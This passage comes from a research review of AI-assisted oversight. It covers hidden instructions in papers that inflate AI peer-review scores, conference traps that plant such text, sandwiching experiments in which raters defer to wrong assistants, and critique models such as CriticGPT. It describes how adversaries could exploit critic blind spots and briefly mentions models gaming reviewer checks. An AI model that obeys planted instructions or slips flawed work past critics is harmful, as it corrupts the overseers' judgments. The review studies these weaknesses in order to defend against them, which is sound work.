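| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74–79% | 63–71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36–78% | 25–68% |

These percentages have very different denominators, because GPT-5.4 originally scored about 96% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, while Gemini 3 Flash scored only 13% that low. With Gemini 3 Flash, the manipulation therefore raised about 8% of all the ICLR 2025 papers to 8 or more. It raised about 29% at NeurIPS 2022, another large AI conference, where Gemini 3 Flash's original scores were lower. A high score from such a lenient model is weak evidence of a paper's quality, even without manipulation.

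The low figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may include some ordinary variation, since the measure counts rises without subtracting falls. They do not show that these models are safe, because the main test used only one blunt instruction. Wording made a large difference in follow-up tests on Gemini 3 Flash, so an author who tried different wordings might have more success.

The reviewer's own request to the AI can also matter. In a test by Lin, hidden text had no effect when the AI had explicit instructions to be critical. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test of instructions taken from real manuscripts. The test could not show that the instructions worked, because the model gave a very positive review without them.

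### Three ways of using an assistant

Hidden text can do almost no harm when a reviewer reads the paper and settles on a score before asking an assistant to polish the report. The reviewer has judged the visible text, which the hidden text doesn't change, and the assistant may never receive the manuscript. If it does, it might soften a criticism, but the reviewer knows what the report originally said and chooses the score. In the simple model from the first section, *r* is close to zero, so the tool's accuracy hardly matters. The ICLR assistant carried slightly more risk because it read the manuscript and could claim that a passage already answered a criticism, but a reviewer could check that claim by reading the passage.

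A reviewer who reads only the assistant's summary decides based on evidence the assistant selected. If the summary doesn't mention that a study lacks a control group, the reviewer has no reason to object. Expertise helps the reviewer notice an implausible claim in the summary, but not a flaw it omits, and the assistant may omit the flaw again when asked more questions. A radiologist given an altered scan is in much the same position, except that the reviewer can open the original paper.

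If the reviewer passes on the assistant's review and score unchanged, *r* is 1 and the formula reduces to

aided accuracy = *a*

When reviewers paste in an AI review without reading the paper, their own ability makes no difference. A professor and a first-year student who paste in the same review submit the same judgment, and hidden text that controls the review also controls the verdict. Human oversight fails completely in this case because a reviewer who has not read the paper has nothing to compare the review with.

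Submitting AI-written reviews may lose information even when papers contain no hidden instructions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that at ICLR 2026, average scores from human reviews predicted final decisions better than average scores from AI-written ones. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, human scores ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 80% of the time, compared with 75% for AI scores. However, area chairs may have discounted reviews that looked AI-written, which would also produce a gap.

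Other reviewers limit how much one manipulated review can change a paper's overall score. If one of four reviewers submits an 8 instead of a 5, the average rises by 0.75 points, but if three do, it rises by 2.25. The same hidden text could raise all three scores, and an area chair might mistake this shared error for independent agreement.

It is hard to say how many reviewers work in each way. In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey of ICML reviewers, 74% of those who used a language model used it to polish their own text and 67% to understand the paper. Among reviewers allowed limited use, 16% admitted to drafting an outline or part of the review with AI and 15% to using it to identify strengths or weaknesses, both against the rules. About 84% of AI users said they checked its output very or extremely carefully, but they may have overstated their care, and the organisers had excluded reviewers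 caught breaking the ban.

The detection company Pangram Labs estimated that about 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI, Naddaf reported in *Nature*. Research cited by Kim and colleagues found that detectors often mistake polished human writing for AI writing, so some of the reviewers behind that 21% may have reached their own verdicts.

### The missing measurement

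Nobody appears to have measured how hidden instructions change the scores that human reviewers submit. Li and colleagues measured only what models wrote, while the ICLR and ICML trials measured human reviewers' scores without hostile text. Combining these results would not show the effect on submitted scores, because that depends on how often reviewers adopt a manipulated verdict, which is unknown.

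The closest evidence comes from conferences that used hidden text themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026 added invisible instructions to manuscripts, telling any AI tool to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer was very unlikely to use both. They estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false match among all the reviews covered by the ban on AI use, and checked every match by hand.

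A total of 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI were found to have broken that agreement in 795 reviews. Those reviews were removed, and 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers were rejected.

Hidden text had therefore passed through AI tools into reviews that people submitted as their own. The phrases appeared in about 1.5% of reviews under the ban and 2.9% under the permissive policy, where the organisers took no action. The true rate of copying is probably much higher, because the trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and a reviewer could avoid it by rewriting the text. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model in some way. Some reviewers who missed the phrases might still have noticed a manipulated verdict, since a stray phrase is easier to overlook than undeserved praise.

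In the organisers' tests, most leading models followed the harmless instruction over 80% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 raised scores in Li and colleagues' study. Some models may resist a request that would plainly corrupt a verdict but comply with one that looks innocent. If so, a model's resistance to blunt requests for praise is weak evidence that it will resist subtler manipulation.

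### Side effects of the trap

NeurIPS 2026 also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the reviewer Sören Auer saw the text after converting a file to another format. Auer assumed the authors had planted it and rejected the paper, then reversed the decision after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers say they tell reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper, but a reviewer who doesn't report it would not get that message.

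Auer objects that the method treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. Some respondents to the ICML survey said the method was "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could get around it. It works only while models follow hidden text, which is the same weakness that lets authors manipulate reviews.

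Conferences can instead keep the AI's opinion separate from the reviewer's. AAAI-26 gave every paper a labelled AI review, without a score, alongside the human reviews. In a survey described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine measures of quality, though reviewers said the AI reviews missed points that a person would probably have caught. With labels, the area chair can see which review a hidden instruction might have influenced, but labelling does not prevent the influence.

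Lin recommends that submission systems compare the text software extracts from a manuscript with the text visible on the page. Mismatches would expose many hidden instructions before the paper reached a reviewer, so the check would work even if the reviewer never opened the paper.

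## Raters checking answers with a chat assistant that is usually right

A peer reviewer who distrusts an AI's summary can read the paper itself, but many overseers have no such source to check. AI developers hire raters to judge a model's answers, and use their judgments to measure or train the model. A rater with no medical training judging an answer about surgery may learn more from asking an AI assistant than from thinking alone, but may be unable to tell when the assistant is wrong.

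To study this, researchers need questions that raters cannot answer reliably but that someone else can mark. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use it to do a task and that of the experts who only judge the result at the end. The non-experts stand in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Those supervisors may have no experts to tell them when a model has misled them, so it is useful to measure how often this happens while experts can still check.

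Researchers still use the design. For example, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want software built but lack the expertise to specify or check it fully.

### An early success

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simple version of sandwiching at the AI company Anthropic. They used four-option multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they did not need experts to mark the responses. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects. The other set, from QuALITY, was about short stories of some 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Participants could chat freely with the model before answering.

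| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model at its best, and 18 to 28 points higher than people working alone. Some said they asked about each answer option separately, restarting the chat in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. Others said they asked for a quotation from the story and then looked it up.

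The experiment was very small, with results from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each task but excluded one from each group because they scored too well alone (84% and 89%) to count as non-experts. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model, which a real supervisor often can't do.

Average confidence on the exam questions rose along with accuracy, from 54% to 80%. When the researchers combined the four participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones, the combined answer had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions and was wrong on about a fifth of those. Participants accepted false claims that sounded plausible, and Bowman and colleagues conclude that the method is not reliable enough for high-stakes use.

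### How much came from people's own knowledge

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations in *Confirmation bias* and suggest a less encouraging explanation for part of the gain. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest, as in the optimistic case from the first section. They could then beat the model without detecting any errors in what it wrote.

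A rough calculation suggests that participants could have reached their exam score just by replacing their guesses with the model's answers. Suppose people know the answers to a share *k* of the exam questions and guess among four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 57.2% means *k* is about 0.43. If they replace their guesses with the model's answers, and the model is also right on 57.2% of those questions, they score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. The participants scored 75.4%. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, somewhat below their actual 76.8%.

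The close match on the exam questions may be partly luck. The model probably did worse on questions that people found hard, in which case careful questioning must have contributed something. But Recchia and colleagues also found that participants sent more messages before wrong answers to exam questions (5.6 on average) than before right ones (4.5), and a second set of conversations showed a larger gap. This fits the idea that questioning the model added little, although people may have chatted longer about harder questions. The pattern did not appear on the story questions, where participants could check the model against the text.

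If the explanation is right, the advantage should shrink as models improve, because there will be fewer questions that a person can answer and the model can't. The advantage would also be poor protection against manipulation, because someone who defers whenever they don't know the answer will accept every wrong answer outside their own knowledge.

### Questions outside the raters' knowledge

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants knew: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5's initial answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. They also taught participants the questioning techniques that had seemed to work for Bowman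 and colleagues.

Participants' accuracy rose from about 56% to 69%, according to a statistical model. Their actual final score was 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all of the assistant's initial answers.

This average combines two very different results. Each participant had one question that the assistant initially got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered that question correctly. Aided accuracy was therefore about 38% on those questions, worse than tossing a coin, and must have been about 82% on the rest. Unaided accuracy was 55% over all questions. If it was about the same on the questions the assistant initially got wrong, the chat lowered accuracy by roughly 17 points on those and raised it by roughly 27 on the others.

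Even the 38% slightly overstates how well participants did. In 20 of those 72 chats, the assistant switched to supporting the right answer and didn't overtly contradict itself afterwards. In 40 others, participants had caught it in a contradiction or pieced together the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that these strategies would not work on a model that was consistently wrong or competent at deceiving people.

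Half the participants also read arguments for both possible answers before the chat. They moved less towards the assistant's initial answer, and they were significantly more accurate than the others when that answer was wrong. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more, and their probability estimates were further from the truth on average. An assistant that is right three times out of four rewards people who trust it confidently, so a measure that makes them more doubtful can look useless until the assistant fails. (The accuracy benefit came from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, so it needs repeating.)

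### Research that strengthened belief in wrong answers

People in that experiment chatted for a median of seven minutes per question, which may not have given them a fair chance. For the other experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions, and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each one online. The participants first estimated the probability of each answer on their own. They then read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, a more advanced model, gave a second estimate, and gave a final one after their research. They knew that GPT-4's answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and the actual rate was again 75%.

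Half of the raters also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. In one problem, raters had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options. Final accuracy was 73% with the lists and 74% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Legal, medical and language experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help a non-expert.

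More worryingly, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than just after reading it, even when it was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one true statement in GPT-4's reasoning may have taken it as support for the conclusion.

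Another possible explanation is that the questions GPT-4 got wrong also had misleading evidence online, which would have persuaded people whether or not they had seen its answer. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how confidence changed in people who researched the same questions without GPT-4. Ten others did the task with web search alone, but the researchers did not choose them at random and reported only their accuracy.

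The ten participants without GPT-4 averaged 73% accuracy, the same as the assisted groups, so GPT-4's answers apparently did not raise the average. But their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 points in the assisted groups. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the assistant seems to have moved both strong and weak researchers towards its own 75% accuracy. If someone manipulated the assistant, an assisted group would probably make shared errors.

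Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) stress, in the version of their paper published at an AI conference, that these results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

### Questions chosen to make the assistant fail

An assistant that is usually right can be wrong almost every time on a particular set of questions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, built such a set. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because text on the internet rarely describes them. Their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, answered incorrectly almost every time. The three stronger models they tried often answered correctly, but all three failed on the hardest question.

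Across five experiments, 3,132 people each answered six of these questions, with or without the AI's advice, and could always decline to answer. When nothing was at stake, people were right on 27.5% of questions without AI and 9.2% with it. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When they could win or lose money, average confidence was still roughly twice as high with AI (73.5) as without it (37.7).

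People with AI also almost stopped saying "I don't know". In the first experiment, they withheld an answer on 6% of questions, compared with 36% for people without AI. When the advice appeared automatically, the rates were 1% and 35%. This matters for oversight because an overseer who admits to not knowing can pass the case to an expert. In the three experiments that scored correctness, when nothing was at stake, people gave wrong answers to about 45% of the questions without AI and nearly 90% with it.

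These losses look far worse than those in Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment, partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. In that experiment, participants were right on about 82% of questions where the assistant's initial answer was right and 38% where it was wrong. If people's behaviour stays the same, the average depends only on the mix:

| Share of questions where the assistant starts out wrong | Average aided accuracy |
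|---|---|
| 25% (as in the experiment) | 71% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 61% | 55%, the unaided level |
| 100% | 38% |

Accuracy can fall from 71% to 38% without any change in the assistant or the people. Someone who wants bad answers to pass could therefore succeed without breaking into the tool, perhaps just by finding a subject on which it fails and sending work on that subject for review. The overseer would still be right that the assistant is usually reliable, and a test on ordinary questions would confirm it.

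The choice of questions does not explain the whole difference. If the AI's advice in the film experiments was always wrong, the simple reliance formula from the first section implies that people adopted it about two-thirds of the time. By the same reasoning, participants in the chat experiment adopted wrong initial answers only about a third of the time. They had been instructed how to look for mistakes and had spent several minutes per question doing so, and the assistant sometimes corrected itself.

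Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an assistant that is usually right. People also defer more easily on film trivia than on something important. But participants brought their everyday expectations of AI to the experiment, and those expectations were badly wrong for these questions.

### What money changed

In three of the film experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. With these stakes, people who had access to AI answered correctly 17% of the time instead of 10% in one experiment, 16% instead of 11% in another, and 14% instead of 7% in the third. They also asked for advice less often when they had a choice. By the same formula, they adopted the AI's answer a little under half the time, down from two-thirds.

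Reminding people of the stakes before every question also seemed to make them somewhat more willing to admit they didn't know. In the two experiments with reminders, people with AI declined to answer 7% or 8% of the time when money was at stake, compared with 1% or 2% when it was not. People without AI declined about 40% of the time. Money corrected part of the problem, but people with AI still got only about half as many answers right as people without it.

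In Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment, offering a £6 bonus made no significant difference. The bonus depended on whether an AI that imitated the participant's questioning would do better on other problems, so it gave participants only a remote reason to take more care. The type of payment may matter too. If an assistant is right 75% of the time and a rater can't tell when it is wrong, accepting every answer is a good way to earn a bonus for correct answers. Marcoccia and colleagues discouraged this by making wrong answers cost money, and their participants could also draw on some memories of the films.

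### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

If people defer to an assistant's conclusion, one remedy is to hide it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always accept it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested what to show instead. Their raters judged whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. The assistant was an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict and a confidence level. A Google DeepMind talk, *Scalable Oversight*, calls this a kind of sandwich because the assistant checks facts better than the raters but worse than experts.

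Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where it was right about 60% of the time. Ten groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the AI's output or none of it. The table shows the most informative comparisons. Figures marked "about" were calculated by applying the study's estimated effects to the unaided score.

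| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence | Significantly above unaided | About 53% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 43% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | About 46% |

The three displays that combined a verdict with confidence or reasoning all caused overreliance. The verdict by itself also seemed to lower accuracy when it was wrong, but that drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Search results and quotations were the only display that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. (Raters who saw only the raw search results did about as well as those without help, and so did raters who saw opposing arguments, a method with a research literature of its own.)

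One reason may be that raters who see only quotations still have to judge for themselves. Another may be that the quotations were often good even when the verdict was wrong. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right and did not check each piece of evidence, so a wrong verdict could come from faulty reasoning about accurate sources. In that case, hiding the reasoning removed the only error. An attacker who planted false web pages, or made the assistant choose misleading quotations, could corrupt the evidence that raters still saw. The experiment did not test such attacks, so it does not show that an evidence-only display would resist manipulation.

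Raters who had read all the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them when offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being at least 80% accurate. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters could apparently do better by trying harder, but seeing the AI's verdict seems to have cancelled that benefit.

The best display changed with practice. In a later round with more experienced raters, accuracy on the low-confidence sentences was 74.1% without assistance and 70.0% with the AI's full output. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. An assistant that improves new raters' accuracy in a test may therefore reduce it once they have more experience.

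Jain and colleagues also tried accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and using a majority vote of raters when it was not. This method was right on 89.3% of sentences when the raters worked unaided and 91.3% when they saw the quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. It depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If someone could make the AI confidently wrong about a claim, no rater would see that claim.

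## Critique models that point out flaws

Raters in Jain and colleagues' study did best when they saw an AI's evidence without its verdict. A critique model, or critic, also leaves the verdict to the overseer. It reads a question and an answer and writes a list of objections, often tied to particular passages or lines of code. The overseer checks the objections, keeps the valid ones and then judges the answer.

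A critique model helps only if checking an objection is easier than finding the flaw. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of a bug in a program, which is easier to verify than to find. They acknowledge that in some subjects an objection may also be very hard to check, such as one that raises economic questions about a plan for dealing with climate change.

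### Flaws in misleading summaries

Saunders and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained a language model both to summarise texts and to criticise the summaries. They did this in three steps:

1. People wrote questions about a text, such as "Summarize the story's setting", and answered them. The model learned to imitate the answers.
2. People wrote objections to the model's own answers, and the model learned to imitate those too.
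3. People judged whether the model's objections were valid and helpful, and the model learned to predict their judgements.

In one example, the summary of a story about a king called "Minecraft Steve" described the setting as a medieval kingdom. The objection was that the summary should have mentioned the video game.

The researchers then asked reviewers to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer texts. Some reviewers worked alone. Others saw up to eight objections from the critic, with those it rated most helpful first, and could adopt, edit or ignore them. Reviewers found about 50% more flaws with the critic. On summaries written by the model, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time with the critic and 54% without it. Most of the additional flaws were minor, although reviewers also found more serious ones.

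Reviewers may accept objections that are wrong, so a longer list of objections isn't necessarily better. The researchers therefore also used summaries that people had written to mislead, each with a hidden flaw that its writer had recorded. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. A rough test gives a *p*-value of about 0.01. The critic helped, but reviewers who used it still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

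The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' objections to be valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted reviewers'. Because the assisted reviewers raised more objections, they also raised more invalid ones, about 0.4 per summary compared with about 0.2.

The 45% combines summaries where the critic pointed out the hidden flaw with summaries where it did not. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether reviewers search less carefully when the critic has missed something. If reviewers found fewer than 27% of the flaws the critic missed, the critic would have made them worse at finding flaws in those summaries.

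### Detecting a flaw and putting it into words

A critic can only help with flaws that it describes, so Saunders and colleagues compared the flaws their model could detect with those it described in its critiques. They had the model write two answers to the same question and used two methods to choose the better one. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, without giving a reason. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, and people chose the answer with the less serious valid objection.

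gap = quality of answers chosen by detection − quality of answers chosen by critique

A positive gap suggests the model can detect problems that its critiques leave out. The gap was positive for summaries and about as large for big models as for small ones. It was also positive for logic puzzles, but negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the model has found a specific flaw and failed to mention it. The model might, for example, recognise a style of writing that often comes with mistakes. A score based on style could still help decide which answers people should examine first, but it would give the overseer nothing to verify.

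### Planted bugs in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended the method to code. They trained CriticGPT, a critic based on OpenAI's GPT-4, as follows:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
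2. The contractors ranked four critiques of the altered code, three from AI models and one based on their own description of the bug.
3. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings.
4. They trained the critic by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.
5. When using the critic, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose one based on its score and its number of objections.

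Planting the bugs meant that there was a known flaw to look for, so contractors could agree more easily on which critiques were good.

In one example, a program was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's location began with that name, so files in another folder whose name started the same way could also pass. CriticGPT pointed out this flaw but exaggerated other problems in the program.

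The researchers compared the critic with contractors who reviewed code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

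The critics also invented many more problems than people did. In a test on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors working with CriticGPT wrote reviews about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and much more thorough than the reviews contractors wrote alone. The teams also invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did. Raters preferred the teams' reviews to the lone contractors' about 60% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes this as assisted reviewers outperforming unassisted ones, but the figure measures which reviews raters preferred, not how often reviewers judged code correctly.

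Contractors often deleted the critic's objections or kept them unchanged, but they added their own less often. They were therefore better placed to correct for flaws the critic had invented than for flaws it had missed.

The researchers also ran a critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had already rated "flawless". People who reviewed these answers with a critique reporting a problem found a serious flaw 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic helped find overlooked flaws, but the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem, and reading the critique may have made people harsher.

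A further experiment directly measured whether people reached the right decision. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a difficult programming problem, and could not run the code. An early version of the critic gave no significant help. To find problems this hard, the researchers had sampled ChatGPT's solutions many times, whereas the critic had only one attempt at each solution. An adversary could use the same imbalance by generating many bad answers and submitting one that the critic doesn't object to. (Training a model to win approval can have a similar effect without an adversary.)

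McAleese and colleagues also found that critics could catch bugs that a detector missed. They trained separate models to detect whether someone had altered a piece of code, without giving an explanation. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

### False objections and missed flaws

A critic model can flag something that is fine or miss a real flaw. A false objection takes time to deal with, but it is a specific claim that the overseer can check. For example, the overseer can test the claim that a program fails on an empty file by running it on one. When the critic misses a flaw, the overseer has no such claim to check, and a clean report may suggest that there are no flaws. A critique that lists three minor faults but omits a serious one can also look thorough.

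Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 programs, of which 100 contain a serious flaw. Alone, the overseer catches 60 of the 100. With a critic, they confirm 90% of the flaws it points out but find only 30% of those it misses, because they search less carefully. (The British breast-screening readers' detection rate fell by a similar proportion on cancers their tool missed.) The share of flaws caught is then

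share caught = (1 − miss rate) × 0.9 + miss rate × 0.3

The critic also objects to some of the 900 sound programs, and the overseer spends 15 minutes disproving each false objection.

| Critic | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Flawed programs that pass | Time spent on false objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40 | – |
| Ordinary | 20% | 10% | 22 | 22.5 hours |
| Twice as many false alarms | 20% | 20% | 22 | 45 hours |
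| Twice as many misses | 40% | 10% | 34 | 22.5 hours |
| Misses every flaw | 100% | 10% | 70 | 22.5 hours |

Doubling the false alarms takes another 22.5 hours but lets no more flawed programs through, whereas doubling the misses lets 12 more through. Once the miss rate is over 50%, the overseer would catch more flaws without the critic.

An adversary only needs to raise the miss rate on the programs they submit. Suppose they submit ten additional flawed programs, whose flaws are of a kind the ordinary critic never catches. Seven get past an overseer who uses the critic, whereas four would get past one without it. The overseer's overall catch rate falls only from 78% to 74%, still well above the unaided 60%, so the critic would still look useful.

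The example depends on people checking false objections and rejecting them. But the students in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulation followed most false directives, and inexperienced radiologists often doubted that spots were healthy when a tool had wrongly flagged them. An adversary may therefore be able to block good work with false objections.

False objections can also make people dismiss real ones. If the overseer in the example grew impatient and confirmed only 60% of the real flaws the critic pointed out, they would catch 54 of the 100, fewer than they would alone.

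Extra AI output can slow reviewers down even when it is useful. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that engineers in trials at Meta took longer over reviews when they saw AI-written fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when the software hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to look.

### What has changed since 2024

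OpenAI's critic models from 2022 and 2024 read one summary or one short piece of code at a time, but critics now review whole software projects. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that AI produces more code than people can thoroughly check. Their automated reviewer at OpenAI can search a project's other files and run code, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). It was reviewing over 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company. OpenAI's own programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

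ZenML also reports that OpenAI tuned this reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing more flaws, so that programmers would continue to trust it. This makes commercial sense, because programmers may switch off a tool that wastes their time. But missed flaws, unlike false alarms, are invisible to programmers, and an adversary benefits mainly from missed flaws.

Training can also produce this caution unintentionally. McAleese and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made CriticGPT's objections more accurate but fewer, until the researchers added the search over 28 critiques. CriticGPT also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Someone trying to get a bug past it would have good reason to try those kinds of error.

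In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz (2025) explained that the same model writes and reviews code, which could lead to shared errors. Trębacz also named two new risks: programmers may rely too much on the reviewer, and models may learn to game its checks.

Outside OpenAI, programmers seem to reject most of what AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that programmers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. This could mean many of the AI's suggestions were poor, or that programmers dismissed good ones. The 16.6% figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, which counts any change made in response to a comment.

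AI critics can also look where human reviewers usually don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One scientist was impressed that an AI had found a possible error in a paper's raw code, which a human reviewer "would not open up". But at least one expert used another AI tool, Claude Code, to check whether an AI's objections were valid, which adds little if that tool makes the same mistakes as the critic.

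There is still little evidence on how current critique models affect people's decisions. Most recent experiments on these critics test only AI models. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for studies that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together.

### Naming the right error

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer test of the difference between detecting a flaw and describing it. It collects long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, and experts marked or described the errors in most of them. AI models had to decide whether each answer, or each sentence in it, was flawed, and then identify the error.

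The table shows the best model's result on each kind of material. F1 measures how well the model separated correct material from flawed, and the last two columns show how often the model and human experts each identified the error marked in the reference annotation.

| Material | Best model's F1 | Model named the error | Human experts named the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
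| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about law | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about Python programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Python arguments with the right verdict but a wrong reason | – | 40% | 26% |

The models' scores for spotting flawed answers and for identifying the errors in them are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would not give the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured. But models that were similarly good at the first task were not always equally good at the second. On science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at separating correct answers from flawed ones, but was worse at identifying the error.

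This matters because an incorrect objection might lead an overseer to accept a flawed answer. Suppose a critic correctly marks a proof as flawed but places the error in step 3 when it is in step 7. The overseer checks step 3, finds nothing wrong and accepts the proof. Both the models and the experts did worst on the last row of the table, which is closest to this situation.

The human scores warrant some caution because the medical figure comes from a single clinician and the researchers selected difficult questions. Experts also disagreed about some errors, and the researchers used an AI model to check whether two descriptions matched. The AI models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so current critics probably do better.

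### AI auditors that trust reassurance

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether AI models react differently to false alarms and false reassurance. In this experiment, AI models rather than people looked for security weaknesses in short programs, using notes from a code-analysis tool. Each program had two versions, one with a real weakness and one in which programmers had fixed it. The researchers sometimes replaced the true notes with false ones that described a missing safety check as present, or an existing one as missing or inadequate.

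One model, deepseek-chat, found 75% of the weaknesses with true notes and 64% when the notes falsely said that a check was present. When the notes falsely said that a check was missing, the model correctly cleared 79% of the fixed programs, compared with 67% with true notes. It apparently searched for the check and found it. Its answers disputed 80% of these false alarms but only 28% of the false reassurances.

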